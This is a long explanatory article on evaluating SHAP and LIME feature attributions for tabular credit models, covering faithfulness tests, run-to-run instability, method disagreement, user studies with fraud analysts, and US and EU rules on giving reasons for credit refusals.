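Testing with a planted column requires a weaker assumption. In a version Sarpong and Commey describe for text classification, researchers add a known shortcut to the training data, confirm that the model uses it, and check whether the explanation ranks it near the top. A lender could add a made-up branch code that reveals the outcome in the training rows. This tests whether a method finds one strong signal, which is easier than ranking several weak, overlapping ones.

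### Deletion and insertion tests

Deletion tests work on real tables because they need only the model and the attribution:

1. Rank the row's features by the size of their attributions.
2. Replace the values with neutral ones, starting with the top feature.
3. Record the model's output after each replacement. The faster it moves away from the original prediction, the better the ranking scores.

An insertion test starts from the neutral row and adds the explained row's values in the same order. The area under each curve gives a single score.

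The choice of neutral value can determine which method ranks first. The table shows how far the applicant's score moves from 0.8 when one feature changes.

| Neutral value | Replace income | Replace employment | Method with the matching ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −0.8 | 0 | Gradient times input (0.8 and 0) |
| Column mean | +0.2 | +0.25 | Marginal Shapley value (−0.2 and −0.25) |

Each method scores best on the test that uses the same reference point as the method. This is why marginal values did better in Chen and colleagues' loan experiment, which reset features to their means.

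Another common score, infidelity, has the same weakness in a form that we can write down. It subtracts a random list of amounts I from the row and measures how well the attribution φ predicts the change in output:

$$\mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(I^\top \phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

The attribution with the lowest score is a least-squares fit to the model's changes. For the lender's linear model, this fit returns the slopes, 0.02 and 0.5, so correctly computed Shapley values score badly. For a nonlinear model, the best attribution depends on how the tester draws I.

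Deletion can also create implausible rows. Replacing the age of a 17-year-old school pupil with the column mean may produce a 39-year-old pupil. The output may then jump because the row is strange rather than because age matters. Methods such as KernelSHAP, which also run the model on rows like this, may look better in the test than they should.

Remove-and-retrain tests mask the top-ranked features throughout the data and train a new model. If the ranking is good, accuracy should fall more than it would after masking the same number of features at random. Duplicated information in tables makes this test less reliable, as it does importance scores based on refitting. For example, if a model uses only the income on the application form, an attribution that gives that column all the credit is correct. The test can still score it poorly, because a retrained model can get the same income from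 the tax return.

Sarpong and Commey cite work by Tomsett and colleagues, who found that several popular scores correlate only weakly with each other and that the method ranked first by one score is often ranked last by another. Sarpong and Commey advise using several different scores and reporting where they disagree. They also describe a minimum check: shuffle the outcomes, retrain the model and see whether the attributions change. If the attributions stay the same, they can't reflect what the model learned, but passing this check doesn't make an explanation useful.

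### Repeated runs of SHAP

A simpler test is to repeat an explanation and check whether the same method gives the same result. Patel compared the effect of binning with the variation between repeated runs. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, by Hwang and colleagues, first released in January 2026, studies this variation itself.

The study used two credit tables, a census income table and a small diabetes table, with decision trees, random forests, boosted trees and two kinds of neural network. Each explanation used 100 background rows. The team varied either the random seed for training the model or the seed for choosing the background rows, made five runs, and compared all ten pairs of runs for each person.

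Retraining generally caused more disagreement than changing the background rows on the two small datasets, and less on the two large ones. The next table shows the effect of changing the background rows for one fixed neural network per dataset, an FT-Transformer.

| Dataset | Training rows | Pairs of runs with different top features | Pairs with different top-three sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 790 | 4.4% | 28% |
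| Diabetes | 313 | 5.9% | 30% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 36,000 | 42.9% | 49% |

On the census data, the top three features differed in 24% of pairs. On Give Me Some Credit, the leading feature changed across the five runs for two thirds of borrowers, so a borrower who asked twice for the main reason behind a score could easily get different answers from the same model.

The median German Credit applicant had three features that ranked in the top three in at least four of the five runs. The paper opens with an unusually unstable case, an applicant with a 94% predicted risk whose top three features in one run were all different from those in another.

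To judge whether the disagreement was large, the team compared it with two random models, or nulls. One of them, the Mallows model, slightly shuffles a shared ranking to give a reference distance between two rankings. For the top three features, the distance is one minus the ratio of features in both sets to features in either set. Replacing one feature leaves two shared out of four, a distance of 0.5, which already exceeds the reference of 0.298 for German Credit. For that dataset, "above the null" therefore means only that at least one of the top three features was different.

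The Dirichlet model randomly divides a fixed total of 0.4 among the features to give a reference for the size of the attributions. With the team's settings, the threshold for a table of ten features is about 0.12. Almost no pair of runs exceeded the thresholds. On Give Me Some Credit, explanations from random backgrounds differed on average by only 0.006 to 0.010 from an explanation that used the full training data. But only 6.7% of the borrowers in that dataset defaulted, so most attributions are probably small and 0.12 is an easy limit to stay under.

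When several features have nearly equal attributions, a tiny change in those values can reorder them. Reporting the features as tied would be more accurate than ranking them.

Using 1,600 background rows instead of 100 reduced the share of top-three feature sets that changed on Give Me Some Credit from 49% to 19%, but required sixteen times as many model evaluations. On the diabetes table, using all the training rows removed almost all the disagreement. Some remained on German Credit because KernelSHAP sampled only 1,024 of the 65,536 sets of features.

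Replacing the background with cluster centres also made repeated runs agree, but often on a different ranking from the one given by the full training data. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from the full-data ones in 89% of comparisons, against 6% for random backgrounds. Fixing the random seed similarly makes one arbitrary draw repeatable without making it more accurate. Analysts should therefore increase the background size until the ranking stops changing, and check the results for a sample of rows against those from the full training data.

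### Disagreement between methods

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods on two tabular datasets, German Credit and a set of seven features for 4,937 criminal defendants. Their six measures of agreement included the share of top features that two methods have in common, the share with the same rank or sign, and the correlation between full rankings.

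For a neural network on the defendants' data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple people. The methods' lists of top five features overlapped more, but the data has only seven features, so two random lists of five would overlap by 71% on average and by at least 60%. Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit, which has more features to rank.

The results for gradient methods suggest that much of the disagreement arose because the methods define attribution differently. Plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the row, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad measure slopes, while gradient times input and integrated gradients measure contributions relative to a reference point, so the two pairs should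 differ even when all four methods work perfectly.

Newer comparisons of SHAP and LIME also show that the two methods agree more on which features are most important than on how they rank. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) used both to explain 100 predictions of a credit-risk model. They shared eight of their ten most important features, but the rank correlation was 0.43, which means they put about 71% of feature pairs in the same order. LIME's top feature, a yes-or-no column for owning a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP.

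LIME and SHAP may also rank features differently because they define attributions differently. Suppose that 10% of borrowers own their homes and a linear model gives that column a weight of w. Default LIME compares owners with non-owners, so its coefficient is w for owners and −w for everyone else. SHAP gives owners 0.9w and everyone else −0.1w, for an average absolute value of 0.18w. LIME therefore ranks rare categories much higher than SHAP does, without any error in either method.

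Agreement between methods can also be misleading. *XALIGN* (2026) visually compares TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME, and treats agreement among them as a practical sign of a robust explanation. On German Credit, all three showed similar patterns for loan duration, credit amount and checking-account status. But KernelSHAP and interventional TreeSHAP estimate the same marginal values, so their agreement supports the calculation without providing independent evidence about the model.

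The choice of model is another source of disagreement. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) isolates this source by studying models that make the same predictions but receive different attributions. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) compares explanations across many models of roughly equal accuracy. SHAP's top features differed in 10–12% of comparisons, and LIME's in almost none. All 27 models of wine quality had the same top feature. The paper takes this agreement as a sign of the feature's true importance, but LIME's smoothing could also produce it. Neither method fully captured the direction in which predictions moved when a feature changed.

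### What SHAP cannot reveal about a small change

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* gives a reason to expect such failures. Its main theorem covers attribution methods that are complete (that is, they satisfy the efficiency axiom) and linear, in the sense that if the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Marginal Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties.

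LIME isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Conditional Shapley values of correlated features aren't linear in this sense, since spending received an attribution of 0.45 for a model that used only income. But they equal marginal values when features are independent, so they don't avoid the theorem in general.

The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the output changes when one feature moves slightly. A lending example shows how the proof works:

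1. If the score depends on income alone, completeness fixes income's attribution as the score minus the average score over the background rows.
2. That average depends partly on people whose incomes are far from the applicant's.
3. We can therefore choose any curve near the applicant, then adjust it elsewhere until the attribution has any value we like.

Take background incomes of 40,000 and 60,000 dollars, and two models for the applicant who earns 40,000.

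| Income (dollars) | Score in model A | Score in model B |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 40,000 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 50,000 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 60,000 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

In both models the average background score is 1, so income gets an attribution of −0.2. No rule based only on that attribution can distinguish the models, even though a raise of 5,000 dollars increases the score by 0.1 in model A and lowers it by 0.1 in model B.

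Any such rule does no better than random guessing in the worst case across the models the theorem allows. A rule that classifies every rising model correctly at least 70% of the time will classify some falling models correctly at most 30% of the time. A positive attribution therefore doesn't guarantee that raising the feature raises the output, and a zero attribution doesn't guarantee that the feature has no effect. The paper cites a study of cancer trials in which near-zero Shapley values were taken to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

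The proof assumes that some background values lie outside the neighbourhood of interest, which is nearly always true. It also assumes that the model comes from a family flexible enough to behave differently near the applicant than elsewhere, as neural networks can. Linear models lack this flexibility. A lender can also rule out model B by requiring that the score never fall as income rises, and the user then knows the direction of income's effect without an attribution.

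The paper also gives an average result, since the worst case may not be typical. For a simple family of curves with random coefficients, the attribution has the wrong sign for the local slope in at least a quarter of cases. Experiments on five tables moved one numerical feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, and SHAP did little better than random guessing. LIME did better on some tasks, but the version tested drew rows close to the one being explained. The result therefore doesn't support LIME's default settings, which use a much wider neighbourhood.

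Two local tests escape the theorem. The gradient gives the right answer for a sufficiently small change. For larger ones, the user can change the feature and run the model again. If the output never changes by more than L per unit of the feature, then n random queries within a distance δ detect an effect of size ε with probability of at least

$$1 - \Bigl(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Bigr)^n.$$

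With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries give a probability of 92%. Searching ten features jointly takes about 20,000 queries to get a probability above 90%, but applicants usually ask about only one or two features. A lender who wants to know whether a raise would help an applicant should score the applicant at several higher incomes instead of interpreting the sign of income's SHAP value.

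### The objection from logic

João Marques-Silva and colleagues argue that SHAP can give credit to features that are irrelevant to a prediction. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A set is minimal if removing any feature from it would lose that guarantee.

*Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two yes-or-no features, where all four possible rows are equally likely. The row being explained has a 1 in both columns.

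| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

As long as $x_1$ is 1, the output is 1, so only $x_1$ is relevant. The expected output is 0.5 when neither feature is known, 1 when only $x_1$ is known, 1.5 when only $x_2$ is known and 1 when both are known. Revealing $x_1$ first adds 0.5 and revealing it second subtracts 0.5, so its Shapley value, the average of the two, is 0. The irrelevant $x_2$ gets 0.5, which is the whole difference between the output and the average output.

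The group also checked all 65,536 yes-or-no functions of four yes-or-no features. In 62% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one row. This happened in at most 10% of the roughly one million rows checked, and an irrelevant feature ranked above all the others in at most 0.16%. Models trained on real tables are not random draws from these functions, so these percentages don't estimate how often a lender would see the problem.

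Marques-Silva attributes the flaw to the value function, which uses expected outputs, and not to Shapley's formula. The proposed correction, nuSHAP, sets v(S) to 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction and to 0 otherwise. In the example, $x_1$ then gets an attribution of 1 and $x_2$ gets 0.

Given this concession, one could reply to the objection that the model does use $x_2$ when $x_1$ is 0, and that learning $x_2$ is 1 raises the expected output. Calling $x_2$ irrelevant assumes that the user wants to know what guarantees this prediction.

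Both questions can matter to the same person. Suppose the lender approves scores of 1 or more, and an applicant earns 20,000 dollars and has no permanent job. The score is 0.4, and with a permanent job it would be only 0.9. Low income alone guarantees rejection, so nuSHAP gives income 1 and employment 0. The Shapley values are −0.6 for income and −0.25 for employment. The applicant can correctly conclude from the nuSHAP values that a permanent job would not have changed the decision, and from the Shapley values that lacking one lowered the score. The lower score matters if the lender also uses it to set interest rates.

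nuSHAP discards a good deal of information in return. Its scores show neither the direction of an effect nor its size. If the prediction is the exact score instead of a decision, only income and employment together guarantee it, so each gets one half however small its weight.

Checking every possible row is impractical for complex models, so nuSHAP looks for exceptions only in a sample, such as the training data. Any column without repeated values in that sample then appears to guarantee the prediction on its own, and all such columns get equal credit. The simplest estimate of conditional Shapley values has the same problem. The approach also allows matching on ranges instead of exact values, which would reduce the problem but again require choosing bins.

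Marques-Silva compared the top five features under nuSHAP and SHAP on eleven datasets, using a measure of overlap where 1 means identical rankings. The average was 0.84 on a small table of iris flowers, 0.37 on the Adult census data, 0.05 on a table of insurance customers and 0, the lowest, on images of handwritten digits. Marques-Silva concludes that SHAP's results are of very poor quality. But the comparison uses nuSHAP as the standard, so it measures how much the two definitions differ and can't establish which one a user needs.

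## How analysts and lenders use tabular explanations

Researchers have to give people explanations and see whether they make better decisions, because comparing two definitions of an attribution can't show which one helps its readers. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) did this with eight kinds of Shapley value in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*. The team works at the University of Porto and at Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software.

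### An experiment with fraud reviewers

Thirty-seven people, five of them professional fraud analysts, reviewed cases from five datasets: high-risk pregnancies, German Credit, home-equity credit lines, the Adult income data and real card payments. For each case, the screen showed the feature values and a risk score from a logistic regression or a boosted-tree model. Except in a control condition, it also showed a bar chart of the four largest attributions and short sentences generated from them, such as "Age value of 70 is high".

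Participants judged each case as "risk" or "no risk", rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and rated each explanation as clear or confusing. They completed 3,735 reviews, about 100 each, and saw the kinds of explanation in random order without knowing which was which.

Some people are more cautious than others, and some cases are harder, so a plain comparison of averages could mislead. The team therefore estimated the effect of each explanation with mixed-effects models, which are regressions that account for these differences. They also adjusted for the dataset, the model's uncertainty and error, and each person's experience.

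| Version | What replaces an unknown feature | Accuracy | Median time | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | Zero | 1.04 | 1.16† | 1.20 | 0.57† |
| Mean baseline | The column's mean | 1.05 | 1.03 | 1.49† | 1.17 |
| Uniform | A random value from the column's range | 0.84 | 1.11† | 1.02 | 0.79† |
| Marginal | Values copied together from a random row | 0.76 | 1.01 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
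| Joint-marginal | Values drawn separately for each column | 1.19 | 1.06 | 1.20 | 1.52† |
| Conditional | Values from rows similar on the known features | 0.99 | 1.05 | 1.58† | 1.23 |
| Counterfactual | Values from generated rows with a different outcome | 1.02 | 1.00 | 1.55† | 1.25 |
| Filtered conditional | Values from rows with scores in a chosen range | 0.79 | 1.04 | 1.30† | 0.68† |

Accuracy and confidence are odds ratios relative to no explanation, and time is a multiple of the time taken without an explanation. Clarity is an odds ratio relative to the average explanation. A dagger marks a statistically significant difference from 1 (p < 0.05).

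No version reliably improved accuracy, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate benefit. For the joint-marginal version, which had the highest estimate, the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.8 to 1.7. If reviewers were right 80% of the time without explanations, that would mean between 76% and 87% with them.

Most versions had no meaningful effect on review time, but the zero baseline lengthened the median review by 16% and the uniform version lengthened it by 11%. Despite these two increases, the paper concludes that the choice of version had no meaningful effect.

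Confidence rose more clearly. If 30% of reviews without an explanation ended in strong confidence, the odds ratio of 1.58 for conditional values would raise that share to about 40%. All eight estimated odds ratios are above 1, which fits the abstract's description of the increase as consistent across explanations, but only four are distinguishable from no effect.

The two versions that raised confidence most, conditional and counterfactual values, were also the least accurately computed. To produce attributions within milliseconds, the team trained a neural network for each version instead of running KernelSHAP on every case. The network chose the same top feature as a long KernelSHAP run in 90% of cases with the zero baseline, but in only 63% with conditional values and 53% with counterfactual ones. These two versions therefore often ranked the wrong feature first, even by their own definitions.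 The study did not measure whether confidence also rose in those cases, but the errors make it harder to tell whether differences between versions come from their definitions alone.

Encoding may have affected the results too. The team replaced categories with whole numbers, so a zero baseline compares a case with whichever category has the code 0. This could be partly why reviewers found that version confusing. It can't be the whole reason, because the mean baseline averages the codes, which makes no more sense, yet reviewers rated that version slightly clearer than average.

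### Test scores and the people reading the explanations

Of the eight versions, reviewers rated the two that did best on standard tests the least clear. One, the zero baseline, had the best deletion score. The other, filtered conditional values, had the best insertion score and concentrated the attributions on the fewest features. The joint-marginal version, which reviewers found clearest, tied for the worst insertion score.

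Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also compared the scores of individual explanations with the reviewers' ratings. No standard score was positively associated with clarity or confidence, and reviewers reported lower confidence when explanations concentrated on few features. This is good evidence against using such scores to predict what people will find clear. It is weaker evidence about whether the scores predict usefulness, because no version improved accuracy, so there was no improvement to predict.

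The paper warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Higher confidence without better accuracy is concerning, but it doesn't show that explanations made people follow the model more often. Testing this would require comparing how often reviewers accepted wrong scores with and without an explanation. Reviewers did make far more mistakes when the model's error was large, which could mean that they followed the score or that those cases were hard for everyone.

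The study also included only five professionals, so it provides little evidence about experts in particular. It took place in a controlled setting, so it could not show whether analysts get better at using explanations over months of work.

Earlier experiments had similar results. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus, Belém and colleagues tested LIME, SHAP and a third method with fraud analysts. Analysts who saw only the transaction data were the slowest and the most accurate. Adding the model's score reduced accuracy, and adding explanations recovered only part of the loss. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2024), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the experiment under conditions closer to the analysts' real work and found no evidence that the explanations helped.

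People can miss a model's mistakes even when the model is readable. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Those who could see the model's weights were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

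### Choosing a reference group for a refusal

A lender may have to explain a decision whether or not explanations help its analysts. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants who are refused credit to the reasons for the refusal. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires the lender to be specific and to include the principal reasons. Telling applicants that they failed to reach the passing score is not enough.

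*Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official commentary on the regulation, describes two acceptable ways to select reasons from a credit score. In both, the lender finds the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of a reference group. The group can be all applicants or only those whose total score was at or slightly above the passing mark. Other methods are acceptable if they produce substantially similar results.

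For a linear model, the shortfall on each factor is its marginal Shapley value when the reference group serves as the background data, so the two methods in the commentary differ only in which rows they use as background.

That difference can change the main reason. Suppose the lender approves scores of 1 or more, and the applicant who earns 40,000 dollars without a permanent job scores 0.8. Of the applicants just above the cutoff, 80% earn 51,000 dollars without a permanent job and 20% earn 26,000 dollars with one. Both groups score 1.02.

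| Reference | Income | Employment | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | −0.20 | −0.25 | Employment |
| Applicants just above the passing mark | −0.12 | −0.10 | Income |
| One of them, without a permanent job | −0.22 | 0 | Income |
| One of them, with a permanent job | +0.28 | −0.50 | Employment |

With two factors, the lender can report both. With twenty columns, the lender has to choose which to report, because the commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. Applicants just above the approval cutoff are the more natural comparison for someone who wants to know what separated them from approval. But they are a smaller group, so their averages are less certain, and those averages can hide quite different combinations of values that give the same score.

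Like this method, the filtered conditional version in the Feedzai experiment selects background rows by their scores. Reviewers found it confusing, but they were reading bar charts about other people's cases, and a refused applicant reading a letter may react differently.

The commentary also requires a lender's reasons to relate only to factors that the system actually scored. This favours marginal Shapley values, since conditional ones can give a nonzero value to a column that the model doesn't use. The commentary doesn't define a factor's score for models with interactions, so a lender using boosted trees has to justify its method itself.

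### Merging, ranking and wording the reasons

Several columns often describe the same part of an applicant's finances. International Banker's *To Improve Financial Inclusion, AI-Powered Credit Models Must Be Transparent and Contestable* (2026) gives the example of a year of bank transactions, which a model might receive as average income, income fluctuation, overdraft frequency and the amount left after essential spending.

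Suppose an applicant's short time with their current employer contributes −0.10 to their score, and three account columns contribute −0.07 for overdrafts, −0.06 for fluctuating income and −0.05 for the amount left over. Employment ranks first if the lender lists every column separately, but the account columns rank first if the lender merges them, because together they contribute −0.18.

Merging can also hide a reason. If the same group includes a high average income that adds 0.15, the group's total is only −0.03, and the letter may omit overdrafts. Under the commentary, lenders may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. A broad label such as "account activity" may also not be specific enough. A sensible compromise is to merge only columns that record nearly the same fact, and to name the column in the group that lowered the score most.

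When ranking the results, the lender should discard factors that raised the score, however large their attributions. It should also check how often the order changes between repeated runs.

Some refusals don't come from the model's score. If a rule rejects every applicant with a past bankruptcy, the commentary requires the lender to name the bankruptcy. If an applicant's score is high enough but a loan officer refuses the loan, the reasons must come from the officer's review. In both cases, an attribution for the score would not explain the refusal.

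A lender may simply write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short or explaining why the factor matters. It must still disclose a factor whose connection with repayment seems obscure, such as the age of the applicant's car. The lender need not advise the applicant on how to get approved.

### The law in December 2026

The clearest US guidance on complex models is no longer in effect. The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) told lenders not to use algorithms that prevent them from giving specific and accurate reasons. It added that methods for explaining a model after the fact are approximations whose accuracy lenders must be able to validate. The CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023) said that ticking a reason on the bureau's sample form is enough only if that reason is specific and was a principal reason for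 the decision.

The bureau withdrew both documents on 12 May 2025 in a Federal Register notice (Federal Register, 2025). The bureau said the withdrawal was "not necessarily final" and that it would not enforce or rely on the guidance during its review. According to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025), the notice covered 67 documents, and lawyers can still use them in consumer lawsuits.

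The withdrawal did not change Regulation B or its official commentary, so lenders still owe applicants specific and accurate reasons. Other parts of the regulation are in dispute. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that two organisations sued on 29 October over the bureau's removal or narrowing of three protections. The bureau's November 2025 proposal covered disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programmes, not reasons for refusal.

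An accurate reason can also leave a fair-lending problem undetected. The Federal Reserve warned in November 2026 that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). An attribution of −0.25 to employment shows that the model used employment data, but not whether employment stands in for a protected characteristic such as race or sex.

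Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that Colorado will impose further requirements on banks from 1 January 2027. Banks must disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show refused customers all the data the AI used, and let them correct errors. A full list of data helps an applicant find a mistake, but it doesn't identify which entries mattered, so it can't replace the principal reasons for a refusal.

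The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice interpreted this right on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet.

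The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. A company that considers some of the information a trade secret must submit it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

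The judgment also suggests that it could be sufficient to tell people to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. Shapley values don't provide this, but rerunning the lender's model shows that an income of 50,000 dollars would have been enough. A lender operating in both markets may therefore need a ranked list of reasons for US applicants and a few recalculated scores for European ones.

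### What a report on attributions should state

To check a lender's reasons, another person must be able to recompute them. Sarpong and Commey published a ten-item checklist for this purpose in July 2026. The first three items cover the question: the model and the output being explained, the features and their groups, and the reference data. The next four cover the method: the value function, the sampling strategy, the axioms satisfied, and the computing budget with its random seeds and uncertainty. The last three cover the evidence: a sanity check, scores for faithfulness and stability, and the method's known weaknesses in that setting.

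The checklist is a proposal rather than an agreed standard. Given the Feedzai results, its faithfulness and stability scores can't replace a test with users. The items needed for reproduction are simpler, and a lender could complete them as follows.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Output | The credit score from a named model version, not the probability of default |
| Encoding | Region enters the explainer as one column, and the pipeline encodes it; incomes are exact |
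| Groups | Three account columns count as one feature; a list gives their names |
| Background data | 1,000 applicants from 2025 with scores between 1.00 and 1.05, saved as a file |
| Value function | Marginal |
| Algorithm and budget | KernelSHAP with 2,000 masks |
| Seeds | One for drawing the background rows and one for the masks |
| Measured variation | The share of refused applicants whose listed reasons changed over ten runs with new background rows |

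It is worth recording which output was explained, because software for boosted trees often explains the log odds rather than the probability, and the ranking of features can differ between the two. The encoding of categories is worth recording too. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues reported their encoding, so a reader can see that their zero baseline stood for an arbitrary category.

Sarpong and Commey illustrate the checklist with a credit-risk model of 14 columns, explained by interventional TreeSHAP with 1,000 reference rows. They list the features as the columns of the dataset but don't state how the model encodes any categories. They also report no sampling error, because the algorithm is exact, but it is exact only for those 1,000 rows. A different sample would give somewhat different attributions, so a lender should report the variation between samples even when it uses an exact algorithm.

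When two analysts get different results, the paper recommends first checking that they explained the same output and the same features, then comparing their value functions and baselines. Each analyst should then compare their result with a calculation that uses a larger compute budget. A difference counts as a real disagreement between the methods only if it remains after these checks.

Even a reproducible explanation can be deceptive if someone designed the model to mislead. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack by Slack and colleagues, who trained models to discriminate on real data but not on the artificial rows that LIME and KernelSHAP generate. Anyone who follows the reported procedure will get the same explanation, which won't show the discrimination. To detect it, an auditor has to compare the model's decisions for real applicants from different groups.
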